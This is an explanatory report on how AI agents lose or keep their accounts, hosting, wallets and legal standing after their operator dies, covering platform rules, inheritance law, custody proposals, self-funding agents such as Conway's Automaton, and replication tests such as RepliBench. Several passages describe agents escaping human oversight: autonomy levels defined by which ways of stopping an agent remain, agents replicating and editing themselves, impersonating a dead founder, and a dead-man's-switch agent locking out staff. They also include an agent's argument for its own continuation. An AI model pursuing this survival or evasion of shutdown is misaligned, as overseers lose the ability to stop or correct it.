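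Under X's *Inactive account policy*, users should log in at least every 30 days, and X may permanently remove an account after "prolonged inactivity", for which the policy gives no exact period. X judges inactivity by logins and doesn't say whether posting through the API counts, so an agent that posts every day could still be considered inactive. A person could keep the account active by logging in every 30 days, for as long as that person is available.

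X may also give an inactive account's username to someone else. Under its inactivity policy, X can't currently release inactive usernames, but Barrientos, in *X Turns Idle Accounts Into Profit With New Username Marketplace*, describes a marketplace that gives or sells them to premium subscribers. Anyone who gets a username there must log in from a device at least once every 30 days. Users who didn't pay for the transfer must also keep their subscription. If it lapses, they have 30 days to restore it before X takes the username back.

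X may also ask a suspended user to provide a phone number or confirm an email address. According to what appears to be a copy of its help text, X may lock an account whose automated behaviour breaks the rules and ask the user to complete a captcha to confirm that they aren't a robot. An agent might be able to solve the captcha, but it can't truthfully confirm that it isn't a robot.

In July 2026, X enforced its rules by removing 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies (Fernandez, 2026, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live*). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop" went against the company's purpose. An approved bot whose operator disappears also has no human in the loop. However, Bier said that most of the removed accounts were spamming posts about AI to attract followers and paid promotions,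 so the operation shows little about how X treats labelled and approved bots.

The operator remains responsible for what the account does. X's terms from 9 October 2026 make users responsible for features that act autonomously on their behalf. An operator who has merely lost interest is still answerable for complaints about the agent.

### Meta, Discord and GitHub

Meta expects automated posts to Facebook and Instagram to go through its API, which is mainly for business Pages and professional accounts. People manage a Facebook Page through their personal profiles, so an agent's Page depends on a personal profile even if the agent never posts from that profile.

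Discord has a separate type of account for bots, which it labels automatically, and it forbids people from automating ordinary user accounts. A developer registers the bot and receives a token, which the agent's program uses to connect. The token keeps working without a phone, but if it leaks and Discord cancels it, someone has to log in as the developer to create another.

That login can have its own phone check. In *Suspicious Activity Trigger Too Sensitive, and Lockouts Too Aggressive*, a Discord user complains that sending too many direct messages in quick succession locked their account until they registered a mobile number, and that removing the number locks it again at once. This is one user's experience, but it suggests that a developer who registers a bot should expect to keep a working number.

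GitHub also allows accounts for software, which it calls machine accounts. A human must register each one, accept the terms on its behalf and take responsibility for its actions. An agent that writes code can use such an account every day, but its operator remains GitHub's contact.

### What a report of the operator's death does

Social networks don't usually learn of a death unless somebody tells them. An X account stays active after its owner dies until someone asks for its removal, according to the *Guide to How Social Media and Tech Companies Handle Accounts* (2025) from VOLS, a New York legal charity. Under X's *Deceased individuals* (2023), immediate family and people authorised to act for the estate can make that request. VOLS says X may ask them for a death certificate, their own identity document, and proof of the family relationship or legal authority.

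WCCF's *Managing Social Media Accounts After a Passing* explains that relatives can have a Facebook profile deleted or memorialised. Facebook adds the word "Remembering" beside the name on a memorialised profile and keeps its posts visible to their original audience. The profile no longer appears in birthday reminders or friend suggestions. Instagram has a similar policy.

Nobody can log in to a memorialised Facebook profile, even with the correct password. An agent that posted as the founder would lose access, and so would a colleague who used her profile to manage the company's Page. An obituary or memorial card is enough to get a profile memorialised, while someone who wants it deleted must normally also show that they are a close relative or represent the estate. A friend could therefore cut off the agent without knowing that it exists. A company can guard against this by giving a second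 person full control of its Page.

Email providers can be slower to act. Microsoft tells relatives who can't get into a dead person's account to cancel any subscriptions and otherwise wait for the account to expire. It freezes an Outlook.com mailbox after a year without activity, deletes the messages shortly afterwards and lets the account expire after two years.

| | X | Facebook and Instagram | Discord |
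|---|---|---|---|
| Are automated accounts allowed? | Yes, through the API; AI reply bots need written approval | Through Meta's API, mainly for Pages and professional accounts | Yes, as registered bots; not through ordinary user accounts |
| Label or link to a person | "Automated" label, named operator and linked human account | People manage a Page through their own profiles | Automatic label; a developer registers the bot |
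| Inactivity | Log in every 30 days; no exact date for removal | Unknown | Unknown |
| What can trigger a check | Automated behaviour that breaks the rules, or spam reports | Unknown | Many direct messages in quick succession, according to one user |
| Report of a death | Removal if family or the estate asks | Memorialisation or removal | Unknown |

### Why a new account doesn't replace the old one

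If an agent loses a social-media account with 12,000 followers, it may be able to open another, but the new one starts with none. The platform controls the list of followers, so unless the agent saved a copy, it may not know who they were. It also can't use the old account to tell them where to find the new one.

X's automation rules also prohibit most quick ways of rebuilding an audience. An automated account may not follow people in bulk or send them unsolicited mentions or direct messages. It may reply to people who contact it first, but they have to find the new account to do so.

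A reputation is even harder to move. People may trust an account because they can read its past posts and see that others have dealt with it for years. If the agent opens a new account, that account has none of this history, and a scammer could also open one and claim to be the agent. On GitHub, other developers may have given the old account permission to change their projects, and each would have to decide whether to trust the new one.

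astral100 describes a similar loss from the other side. When Cassi went offline, her conversations stopped partway through and proposals she was developing went silent. Her saved memory files didn't restore those working relationships.

An agent can tell its followers about a second place to find it, such as a website or a mailing list, while the first account still works. This saves part of the audience, provided the second place doesn't depend on the same mailbox and payment card. A signed statement on the website would help people tell the real successor account from an impostor.

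### Portable identity on the AT Protocol

The AT Protocol, which Bluesky uses, gives each account a permanent identifier, called a DID, that doesn't depend on the company hosting the account. Other computers use the DID to find the server that holds the account's posts and list of follows. When the account moves to another server, someone updates the DID's public record with the new location. The DID stays the same, so followers don't have to follow the account again.

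Whether an agent can make such a move depends on who holds its rotation keys, the secret keys that can authorise changes to the record. For an ordinary Bluesky account, the hosting company holds them. A user who wants to leave asks the current host to sign the change, and the host emails a confirmation code to the address on the account. If that mailbox has closed, the agent can't complete the move on its own.

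The most common type of DID, did:plc, allows up to five rotation keys in order of priority. An operator can add a key that ranks above the host's. Anyone with that key and a recent copy of the account's data can move the account even if the host has shut down or won't cooperate. If someone misuses a key, the holder of a higher-ranked one has 72 hours to undo the change.

An extra key helps only if a copy is still available after the operator disappears. If the only copy was on a laptop that the family wiped, the account depends on its host again. If the agent holds the key, it can move the account itself, but anyone who steals the agent's files can try to do the same. Leaving a copy with a trusted colleague is a useful precaution in either case.

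A less common type, did:web, ties the identity to a domain name and has no rotation keys. Whoever controls the domain controls the record. If the registration lapses and a stranger buys the name, the stranger can take over the social identity.

Moving the account doesn't move the program behind it. astral100 argues that an agent's rules can already move between hosts and its schedule could too, but that running them on a different model produces a different agent with the same memories. If the operator disappears, a portable account keeps the agent's name, posts and followers together until someone can run the agent again.

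astral100's proposed solution is for a custodian to take over the agent's bills and supervision while its DID stays the same. The essay leaves open who would hold the rotation keys during that time. Since the holder of the highest-ranked key can move the account or shut out the other key holders, a custodian would need to settle that before paying the first bill.

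## Who else can recover the accounts

When an operator dies, falls ill or goes out of business, someone else, such as an executor, a relative with a power of attorney, a fellow director or a liquidator, may have the right to deal with providers. That right doesn't always give them a working login. Many providers will hand over a copy of the data, or close the account, without letting anyone take it over. A copy of the memory files is enough to restart an agent on another server, but it doesn't restore the agent's mailbox, followers or prepaid credit.

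### Executors, attorneys and the American uniform act

An executor is the person named in a will to settle a dead person's affairs. If there is no will, a court usually appoints an administrator with much the same powers. If the operator is alive but incapacitated, the person who can act is an attorney the operator appointed earlier under a power of attorney, or a conservator a court appoints. A power of attorney ends at death, so a sister who managed a sick operator's accounts under one must stop when he dies unless she is also his executor.

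Most American states have adopted a version of the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), a model law usually shortened to RUFADAA. It covers executors, attorneys, conservators and trustees, but not relatives or friends who have none of these roles. If the operator left conflicting instructions, they rank in this order:

1. The operator's choice in the provider's own online tool, provided the operator could change it at any time.
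2. The operator's instructions in a will, trust, power of attorney or other record.
3. The provider's terms of service.

If the provider's terms don't cover the question, the act's default rules apply. The act ranks a provider's online tool above a will, so if an operator used the tool to keep their mailbox private, that choice overrides even a later will that leaves the mailbox to a business partner. States can change this order, and the Wisconsin Legislature considered a bill that put wills ahead of online tools.

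The default rules protect messages more strictly than other files. An executor can read the operator's email only if the operator consented or a court orders it. Otherwise the provider supplies a catalogue of who wrote to whom and when. This can alert an executor to an agent they didn't know about, because it would list monthly emails from a hosting company. An agent's memory files probably count as ordinary files, because nobody sent them to anyone, so an executor could ask for them without proof of consent.

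The provider decides whether to give the executor full access, partial access or only a copy. It doesn't have to let the executor take over the operator's contract. Under the model law, it has 60 days to respond after receiving the right documents.

That can be too slow to save the agent. Suppose an operator dies on 1 April, a court appoints the executor on 1 July and the provider takes the full 60 days, so the copy arrives on 30 August. If the operator's card had failed in early April, AWS could have erased the disk by late July, and a cheaper host could have done so in April. Keeping the hosting bill paid is therefore more urgent than asking for the data.

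A computer in the operator's home is simpler, because an executor with authority over the machine may also open the files on it, which could include working API keys. However, the act forbids an executor from using this authority to impersonate the operator, so letting an agent keep writing to people in a dead founder's name would be risky. The Uniform Law Commission also warns that federal courts may not treat the act as settling whether someone broke federal hacking laws. In Canada, myalternatives.ca's *What Happens to Your Online Accounts When You Die?* warns that logging in can be a crime even for an executor who has the password.

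Recovering accounts takes more preparation when the operator is incapacitated. Someone who holds the operator's power of attorney can read the operator's messages only if the document expressly allows it. A conservator needs a court's permission to access the operator's digital accounts, but one with general authority over the operator's property can ask a provider to suspend or close an account for good cause.

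### Inherited accounts in Germany

German heirs have a stronger claim. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook had to give the parents of a dead 15-year-old girl access to her memorialised account, because her contract with Facebook had passed to them. Raw Story's *Logging off life but living on* compares this to inheriting a bank account or a house.

Facebook responded with a USB stick containing a PDF of more than 14,000 pages. In 2020 the court decided that this wasn't enough and that the parents had to be able to move around the account as their daughter had, although they could not post from it. Under RUFADAA, a copy could have been enough.

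A hosting contract can pass to German heirs in the same way, along with its debts, so they may be able to keep an agent running by paying for its server. But they may shut it down instead if they follow the host's instructions. Hetzner's *Overview* (2025) tells heirs without a login how to terminate the whole account. They write to support, list every service, allow 30 days for processing and pay any outstanding invoices. Hetzner may delete the data immediately after cancellation, so heirs who want the agent's memory should ask for a login or a copy first.

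### Google's and Apple's tools

Google's Inactive Account Manager lets a user decide what happens to their data after 3, 6, 12 or 18 months without activity. The user can name up to ten contacts. Google warns the user a month before the deadline, and if the user doesn't respond, the contacts can download the data selected for them, such as Gmail messages or Drive files. When Zeltser tested the tool, the contact received an email two days after the deadline and had three months to download the data.

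The contacts receive a copy of the data but no login, so they can't receive a new password reset email or add a card to a Google Cloud project. They get access only if the user set it up in advance, according to Digital Death Directory's *Google*, an entry in a University of Manitoba guide.

An agent that reads and sends email through the operator's own Gmail account could also prevent the tool from starting, because Google may treat the account as active long after the operator has died. Giving the agent a separate account avoids this. The operator should also check whether they have told Google to delete their data after the waiting period, since that could remove a mailbox the agent still needs.

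An operator can name a Legacy Contact for their Apple account, who can later request access with a special key and the operator's death certificate. That person can get photos, messages, notes, files and device backups for three years. They can't get the saved passwords, passkeys or payment details they would need to keep an agent's accounts going. If the operator hasn't named a Legacy Contact, Apple generally asks relatives for a death certificate and may also require a court order.

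### When the operator is a company

If the translation company holds the accounts in its own name, it remains the customer after its founder dies. Another administrator can log in and replace the card. If the founder was the only administrator, the company must regain access and may also need to appoint someone to act for it.

Whether someone else can recover the login depends largely on which email address the operator used. If the account uses a company address, AWS (2019) advises the company to have its email administrator pass on the password reset. If it uses a personal address, the company must ask the former administrator, which is impossible if she is dead. AWS's support staff don't change the password themselves.

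A company that still owns its domain can re-create a deleted mailbox and request a password reset, as AWS explains. If it groups several AWS accounts into one organisation, the administrators of the main account can also enable password recovery for the others. But if the login also requires a second factor on the founder's phone, a password reset won't be enough. The company would have to ask AWS to remove that check, which can take several days and require a notarised statement.

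Authority to act for the company comes from company law. Qonto, a French provider of business accounts, says that after a manager's death the shareholders must appoint a replacement or liquidate the company. If the founder was the only director and shareholder, there may be nobody left to do either. In the United Kingdom, the standard rules for newer companies let the founder's executor appoint a director by written notice, but an older company may need a court order.

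A liquidator can use or close the company's accounts, but has a duty to creditors and none to the agent. The agent might keep running if a buyer wants the whole business, including the domain, customer list and memory files. Some registries have a procedure for transferring domain names in these cases. OVHcloud describes one for domains managed by AFNIC, the .fr registry, after a compulsory liquidation, a death or a court decision.

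AWS's agreement normally requires AWS's consent to transfer an account, but the company consents in advance to most transfers between companies. The account must have no outstanding balance, and the new holder must immediately enter its own billing and contact details. The old holder also has to hand over the main login, so the sole administrator's death can block a sale too. In a comment on AWS's instructions, one customer reports that a sales representative called the procedure impossible and told them to copy everything into a new account.

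Even a dissolved company can sometimes be restored. In the United Kingdom, a former director or shareholder can usually apply to restore a company within six years of its dissolution. Restoration brings back the company's legal existence, but it does not recover a server that the host has already erased.

### What a hosting company asks for

DreamHost's *Gaining access to accounts of the deceased or incapacitated* sets out an unusually complete procedure. The person in charge of the estate sends the American hosting company:

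- their own identity document;
- the username, email address or website name of the account;
- a copy of the death certificate, if the customer has died;
- a will, trust, court ruling or other document that gives them authority over the account or estate.

A business partner who already has the login can keep using the account and should update its contact details. A partner without the login can ask DreamHost to verify that they paid for the account or own it. A client whose website was in a dead developer's account has to ask the estate for the files. If the client owns the domain, they can point it to a new server in the meantime.

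Other companies offer less. Turbify, another web host, can typically transfer a dead customer's domain name but not the contents of the account. If an agent's operator died, a similar request could therefore recover the agent's web address but not any memory stored in the account.

According to Digital Death Directory's *Amazon*, nothing changes on an Amazon account until somebody reports the owner's death. The estate's representative can then ask Amazon to close the account, which also ends any AWS service under the same login. An executor who doesn't know about AWS could therefore shut down the agent's server while trying to close a shopping account.

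### Lost wallet keys and accounts that can't be transferred

If only the operator held the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, no provider can restore access to it. The executor may legally own the coins but can't move them without the private key. Most wallets can recreate the key from a backup phrase of 12 or 24 words. If nobody can find the key or the phrase, the coins can't be recovered.

Someone else may be able to recover coins held at an exchange, because the exchange controls the keys. Kraken, for example, lets an estate's representative claim them with a death certificate and proof of appointment.

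If the agent has the only copy of a crypto wallet's key, it can spend the coins but the heirs can't. If the hosting company then erases the disk, the coins are lost. An operator can avoid this by storing the wallet's backup phrase with their important papers, but not in the will itself, since wills often become public.

A wallet that needs any two of three keys is safer still. If each key independently has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing access is 2.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single-key wallet. A thief would also need two keys. The agent could hold one, the operator another and a trusted colleague the third.

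An heir can sometimes restart an agent even if its account can't be transferred. OpenAI, for example, won't move prepaid credit to an heir's account, but an heir who has the agent's files can buy new credit.

### A proposal for custody

astral100 proposes an arrangement for keeping an agent running when its operator disappears. It would begin when the bills go unpaid or the operator stops checking in. A custody fund would pay for computing during a grace period while the agent's contacts learned that it needed a new custodian. The custodian would then take over the bills and supervision, and the agent would keep the same model, memory and online identity. If nobody came forward, the agent would shut down and its data would remain available for a possible revival.

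The grace period needn't be expensive. An agent that spends $50 a month on its model and $25 on its server would need $225 for three months. It is harder to arrange for someone to become the account holder and accept responsibility for what the agent does. astral100 acknowledges that there are no standard custody agreements, no services to hold the computing funds and no legal framework. The agent can also keep the same model only until the provider retires it.

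As an agent, astral100 would benefit from such a system, but it concedes that custody would preserve an agent's mistakes and bad habits along with its useful knowledge. The case for custody is strongest when other people rely on that knowledge. If the translation company's agent has two years of notes on customers' preferred terms, a successor could reasonably want to keep the agent running.

### The case for letting an agent lapse

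*Downtime and End of Life* takes the opposite view, that an agent should become less active when it loses contact with its operator. The agent's instructions may be out of date, and nobody is there to correct them. The design therefore forbids the agent from looking for another way to communicate or guessing what its operator would want. It also sets the agent's accounts to delete themselves after a period of disuse, where providers allow this, so that a thief can't take them over years later.

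The document distinguishes an agent's knowledge from its authority. People can keep its notes and records after it stops, but its permission to act should end. The law treats human representatives similarly. A power of attorney ends when the person who granted it dies, and an executor takes over. An agent can keep spending a dead person's money unless somebody builds in a similar limit.

This is a persuasive argument for stopping an agent that can send money, sign contracts or publish under someone's name. It is weaker for an agent that only reports the local weather, because stopping it abruptly might inconvenience people more than letting it run for another month. The design could also harm operators who fall ill and recover, since they could return to find the agent's accounts gone.

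### Naming a successor or planning a shutdown

An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing a successor or planning a shutdown. A successor makes more sense when customers or colleagues depend on the agent. The successor should agree to the role and have their own login to the server, model account, domain registrar and billing pages. A separate login is safer than a shared password because the operator can revoke it if the successor changes jobs. DreamHost, for example, lets customers add users with limited access and record who should receive the account after a death.

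The successor also needs a written list of the agent's dependencies and enough money to cover the first few months. Testing the handover is worthwhile, because a successor who can't restart the agent and change its payment card while the operator is available to help probably won't manage it later.

A planned shutdown suits a personal experiment or an agent that nobody else wants to supervise. It needs no successor and limits the bills left to the estate. The simplest version is a timer that the operator must reset every 30 days. If they don't, the agent stops taking on new work, tells its regular contacts that it is shutting down and saves a copy of its memory. An ordinary script should then cancel its keys and switch off the server, because the agent can't finish the job once it has lost access to its model.

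The plan shouldn't include anything drastic. *Dead Man's Switch Autonomous Agents* describes a hypothetical founder whose agent waits seven days after her last sign of life, then locks employees out, moves company funds and publishes confidential documents. It argues that a living person should approve such actions, and that the system should otherwise enter a safe state. A holiday without internet access could trigger the same timer, so the first step should be a warning, and the operator should be able to reverse as many later steps as possible.

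The translation company could combine both plans. If the founder missed a check-in, the agent would alert another director and continue answering customers for 30 days. Unless the director approved an extension by then, the agent would stop and direct customers to a human colleague.

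## Services an agent can buy without its operator

If no executor, colleague or custodian takes over the accounts, an agent can outlast its operator only by paying for what it needs itself. During 2026 several companies began selling servers, domain names, bank accounts and model access in ways that don't require an agent to fill in a web form. Most of these services still have a human customer, who has fewer forms to complete. A few providers deal with whoever controls a wallet and don't ask for a name. The difference is hard to notice while the operator is around, so the useful questions about each service are whose identity the provider checked, whose money it takes and who would have to answer a notice.

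### Paying per request with x402

The web's technical standard has reserved the code 402, "Payment Required", since 1997, but for decades no standard way of paying went with it. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created one, called x402, and AI Central reports that it handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation in April 2026. A payment works like this:

1. The agent's program asks a server for something, such as a search result or an answer from a model.
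2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the currencies it accepts and an address to pay.
3. The program chooses an option, signs a payment with its wallet's private key and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server checks the payment, or leaves the checking and collecting to another company, called a facilitator.
5. The server sends the result and a receipt.

Agents usually pay in USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. Polygon, a blockchain network that supports x402, says the whole exchange takes two round trips and requires no sign-up, API key or contract.

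Each of those omissions removes something that could lapse once the operator is gone. The agent has no account that the seller could flag or close for disuse, no key that could expire, and no card that a bank could block. In Fireblocks's version, each signature covers a single transfer of a fixed amount, so nothing needs renewing. Coinbase also allows looser terms, such as those under which the agent authorizes a maximum and the seller charges only for what the agent used.

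The agent still has its wallet after the operator disappears, but refilling it is hard. People usually buy USDC with money from a bank through an exchange that checks their identity. Without the operator, the wallet receives funds only if customers pay the agent in cryptocurrency or somebody sends it a gift. Nobody is watching prices either, so the agent's program needs a fixed limit on what it will pay for each request.

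An agent that pays through x402 may still be spending its operator's money. Circle, which issues USDC, says x402 covers only the negotiation, and the payment method determines how the money moves. SiliconANGLE describes a Coinbase tool that lets an agent trade from a user's account and buy services through x402. If that user died, Coinbase could freeze the account much as a bank would. Circle can also freeze USDC at a particular address, even if only the agent controls the wallet.

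Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* repeats a figure of nearly 500,000 active AI wallets using x402 by early 2026. The count doesn't show how many belonged to agents without an operator, probably a minority. Sellers may bring back some form of sign-up. AI Central notes that European sellers must calculate sales tax from the buyer's location, which an anonymous wallet doesn't reveal.

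### Accounts that an agent opens in the operator's name

On 30 April, Cloudflare (2026) announced an arrangement with Stripe that looks like a large step towards agents' independence from their operators. An agent can open a Cloudflare account, register a domain, start a paid subscription and obtain an API token from a command line. In Cloudflare's demonstration, the agent starts with no account and ends with a working website on a new domain.

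A human user has to sign in to Stripe first. The agent then picks a service from a catalogue, and Stripe vouches to Cloudflare for the user's identity. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and returns the credentials to the agent. If an account already exists, the user must approve the agent's access. Stripe also sends a payment token that lets Cloudflare bill the user without showing the agent a card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with each provider. A human must also accept Cloudflare's terms of service.

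The user is therefore the account holder and the payer, although the agent does the setup. Suppose the translation company's founder had signed in to Stripe and let the agent set up a website this way before she died. The day after her death, the account, domain and token would still work. Charges would continue until her bank blocked the card, and Cloudflare's notices would go to her email address. The agent might be able to add another Cloudflare product within its $100 limit, as long as its Stripe login lasted.

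Replacing a lost supplier would be harder. The agent would need a person to accept the new supplier's terms. If the founder had once opened an account there with the same email address, the supplier would ask her to approve access. If her card had failed, the agent would ask her for another payment method and get no answer. An agent that controlled her browser might complete some of these steps, but it would be agreeing to contracts on behalf of someone who had died.

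The spending limit protects the estate less than it appears to, because it applies to each provider separately. An agent using five providers could spend $500 a month without exceeding it.

Cloudflare invites other platforms with signed-in users to take Stripe's role. An agent could then open accounts through a coding tool, for example, but the process would still start with someone's login.

Cloudflare Wallets, announced in August 2026, divides the money in a similar way. According to AI Central, a human holds the funds in an Account Wallet and gives each agent a Virtual Wallet with a spending cap. If the human disappeared, the agent could presumably keep spending the money already deposited. The service also looks for unusual spending, so it could flag the agent as a card issuer might.

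### An agent that pays its own host

Conway Research's *Automaton* is an open-source program for agents that have no human customer. A person has to start each agent and give it a name, a first instruction and its creator's wallet address. The program then generates its own Ethereum wallet and uses it to get an API key from Conway Cloud, a hosting service. It can then rent Linux servers, use models and register domains, paying in stablecoins. According to the project's README, no human needs to set up an account.

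The README lists four states, which depend on the agent's balance:

| State | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a leading model and runs its scheduled checks often |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops inessential tasks |
| Critical | Uses the model as little as possible and looks for any source of income |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

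The README mentions no grace period after the balance reaches zero, so an assessment should assume none. It also doesn't specify how long Conway Cloud keeps a stopped agent's files. The creator can add money with a single command, so a creator who has only lost interest can still rescue the agent.

A balance of $300 would keep an Automaton that costs $75 a month running for four months. If it earned $45 a month, the balance would fall by only $30 a month and last ten months. The cheaper states would extend both periods but make the agent less capable.

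An Automaton avoids the payment card and the identity check by depending on Conway for almost everything else. Conway provides its server, API key and access to models, which other agents would normally buy from three companies. Sigil, the project's creator, writes in the README of having bought more physical servers for Conway Cloud, so somebody with a name and a means of payment is still buying hardware for these agents. If Conway ran out of money or its owners abandoned it, every Automaton there could stop at once, including those with ample funds.

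Conway has suppliers too. Its README lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so Conway could run it on its own machines, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google control access to the other three. If Anthropic closed the account through which Conway buys Claude, every Automaton using Claude would have to switch models that day. All four models are several months old, and an agent can't move to a successor until Conway offers it.

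An Automaton generates its own wallet key, so no wallet company can lock it out. Many other agents depend on a company that hosts their wallet and has its own login and rules. An Automaton's key still needs a backup somewhere other than the rented server.

The program also comes with three fixed rules, one of which forbids the agent from denying what it is or misrepresenting its actions. An Automaton that followed this rule couldn't pose as its creator to pass an identity check, so it couldn't use services that require one. But the rule is an instruction to a language model, and models don't always follow instructions.

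There is little independent evidence of how well any of this works. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* says nobody has yet verified whether Conway Cloud can deliver at a meaningful scale. It credits Conway with combining wallets for agents, x402 and scheduled wake-ups, all of which already existed. It also reports that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin thinks agents that lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI are a move in the wrong direction. An Automaton whose creator has died no longer has that loop, because the README gives only the creator the right to audit the agent's changes to itself.

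### When earnings cover costs

Qu and colleagues give a condition for an agent to fund itself. Over some period, such as a week or a month, its expected revenue must be at least equal to its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the cost of running the model (inference), outside tools and APIs, servers and storage, transaction fees, and calls wasted on failures and retries. If an agent spends $50 a month on its model, including failed calls, and $25 on its server, it must earn $75 plus any fees. A busier agent must earn far more. The paper cites a model that costs about a dollar an hour as an example of how cheap agents are becoming. Running an agent nonstop at that rate would cost $720 over 30 days.

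Meeting the condition on average doesn't guarantee survival, because bills arrive in bad months too. Suppose the $75 agent has an even chance each month of earning $160 or nothing. Its average income of $80 is enough, but if it starts with $100 and its income arrives before its bills, it has a 38 per cent chance of running out of money within four months. Starting with $300 cuts that to about 6 per cent. An operator who wants an agent to support itself should therefore check its reserve as closely as its average income.

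The paper places agents on four levels of independence. Each level removes one way of stopping the agent:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, with accounts, computing and money from a human sponsor | The sponsor's accounts or money ending |
| 2 | Hold its own money and cover its costs | Its host, or an account that requires an identity, shutting down |
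| 3 | Start copies of itself on other hosts | Others removing copies faster than it starts new ones |
| 4 | Change its own code and strategy as conditions change | No single company or authority, by the paper's definition |

By this measure, an agent using the Cloudflare and Stripe arrangement is at level 1, however many accounts it opens. The Automaton is harder to place. Its README describes replication and self-modification, which belong to levels 3 and 4, but the copies it describes run on Conway Cloud like their parent, so one company could stop them all. In terms of what happens after the operator disappears, an Automaton that covers its costs is at level 2, while one that doesn't can run only until its creator's last deposit is spent.

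Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility but concede that no complete example exists yet. They cite low success rates on freelance work and find little evidence that agents can support themselves for long periods. Small early mistakes can build up over a long job, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions may get worse at tasks it used to handle. They know of no comprehensive benchmark that measures revenue and costs together, so an agent can score well on a task that loses it money. Most existing agents with their own wallets depend on a single kind of income, usually from issuing meme coins, a type of joke cryptocurrency.

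They answer these doubts by arguing that an agent can specialise and doesn't need to be profitable all the time. Specialising is plausible. Intermittent income helps only if the agent can cut its costs between jobs or cover them from savings, because a host charges for an idle server as well as a busy one.

### Did an agent form its own company?

A company can hold a bank account and sign contracts, so an agent with its own company might seem to get past the identity checks that keep it at level 2. In May 2026 a start-up called ClawBank announced that its agent Manfred had done this. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reports that Manfred completed a tax form, received an employer identification number (EIN, a US business tax number) and opened an insured bank account, and that no human signed the founding documents.

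The story relies largely on statements by Manfred's developer, Justice Conder. Claw Times identifies him as the founder of Fraction Software LLC in Kent, Ohio, and quotes him as saying that, to the company's knowledge, this was the first such case. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* is more careful and presents the filing as the developers' claim.

A human almost certainly stood behind the company. The IRS, the American tax authority, requires an EIN application to name a "responsible party", who must be an individual with a taxpayer number unless the applicant is a government body. A bank must also identify the people who own or control a company before it opens an account. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* says that Conder signed as the company's legal guarantor. It cites no document for this, but he is the most likely person.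 The EIN application would show who was named, but the IRS doesn't publish those applications.

Manfred may well have filled in the forms without help. That would show that software can complete the paperwork, but not that a company can exist with nobody behind it. Conder also chose the task in a later case, when two agents agreed a contract over a logo in July. He told Unchained that he had given them the single goal of finding another legal entity and buying or selling something.

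### Bank accounts with a human owner

Meow, a financial technology company in San Francisco, opened its banking service to agents in April 2026. In May its chief executive announced that agents could also form the company that holds the account (Arvanaghi, 2026, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*). The Miami Herald article describes an agent completing the identity check as part of a single prompt, but *Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026) calls that check the one step that requires a human.

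The agent signs up with a business email address and reads the confirmation code from the inbox. It then sends the owner a link from Plaid, an identity-checking company. The owner spends about five minutes entering their social security number, photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. The bank must identify anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company. Owning it through another company doesn't avoid this, because the bank traces the ownership back to real people.

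Meow describes the business as the verified account holder and its agents as delegates. By default, an agent can view the account and prepare payments, but a person must approve each one. If the translation company's founder were the only approver, new payments would stop when she died, even with $50,000 in the account. An owner can instead let the agent pay without approval, in which case it could keep paying until the bank learned of the death and restricted the account.

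According to *Founder Identity Verification* (Crawford, 2026), Meow reuses the owner's verified profile when an agent forms another company, instead of repeating the identity check. An agent might therefore be able to start a company after its operator's death without triggering a new check. The filing would be false because it would name a dead person as the owner.

### A company has renewal dates too

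A company also has recurring costs. According to IncNow's *How to Open a Bank Account for an LLC* (2025), the document that forms a limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware must name a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company. Registered agents usually charge a yearly fee and can resign if it isn't paid. Delaware also charges LLCs an annual tax. An AI agent with access to the company's money could pay both, and should record the due dates with those for its domain and server.

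Income tax is harder for an agent to handle alone. Arvanaghi explains that the owner of a single-owner LLC normally reports its profits on their personal tax return. The agent can prepare the figures but can't file as the owner, and if the owner dies, the executor has to deal with the return.

The owner's death can also end the company. In Delaware, an LLC whose last member dies is dissolved unless the estate agrees to continue it within a set period, which is 90 days by default. If the founder had put the agent in a one-person LLC and died on 1 April, her executor would have until 30 June to agree, and might not have heard of the company by then.

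Xu (2026) similarly concludes in *The Agent Economy* that agents in general would still depend on human directors or beneficiaries if they were incorporated through a shell company or trust. Xu would prefer agents to use blockchains to avoid that dependence. What an agent could buy would then depend on its wallet and on which vendors accept payment from it.

Lawmakers could create a legal form designed for agents. A proposal in Fortune (2026) would have Delaware recognise an "artificial intelligence company", partly so that people harmed by an autonomous system have somebody to claim damages from. Qu and colleagues see the same advantage in a limited legal status, but warn that developers could use it to avoid responsibility. They would let courts freeze the agent's funds, and the people who profit from the agent would remain liable. Ohio, by contrast, is working on a law to deny AI systems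 legal personhood, according to Rentier Digital.

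## What agents have obtained in tests and public trials

To use these services, an abandoned agent must sign up, pay and keep what it sets up working. In simulated tests in early 2025, models were already good at renting servers, but all of them failed an identity check. On the real internet, agents that kept public logs usually got stuck sooner, at a sign-up form. Most of those that published their finances earned far less than they cost to run.

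### Simulated sign-ups and identity checks

In April 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute released *RepliBench*, a set of tests that measure whether an agent could copy itself across the internet without human help. The agent would have to obtain its model's files, get money or computing power, install itself on new machines and keep running there. An agent that has lost its operator needs much the same things, although it doesn't need the model's files if it rents access to a model.

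The researchers divided these abilities into 20 groups of tasks. In one, the agent signs up for an AWS account and completes email and text-message checks. In another, it tries to get an invented person past a simple identity check. Everything ran in a closed environment that simulated hosting companies, payment processors and other outside services wherever possible. Because the text messages were simulated, the AWS task tested whether a model could work through the sign-up steps, but not whether it could get a phone number.

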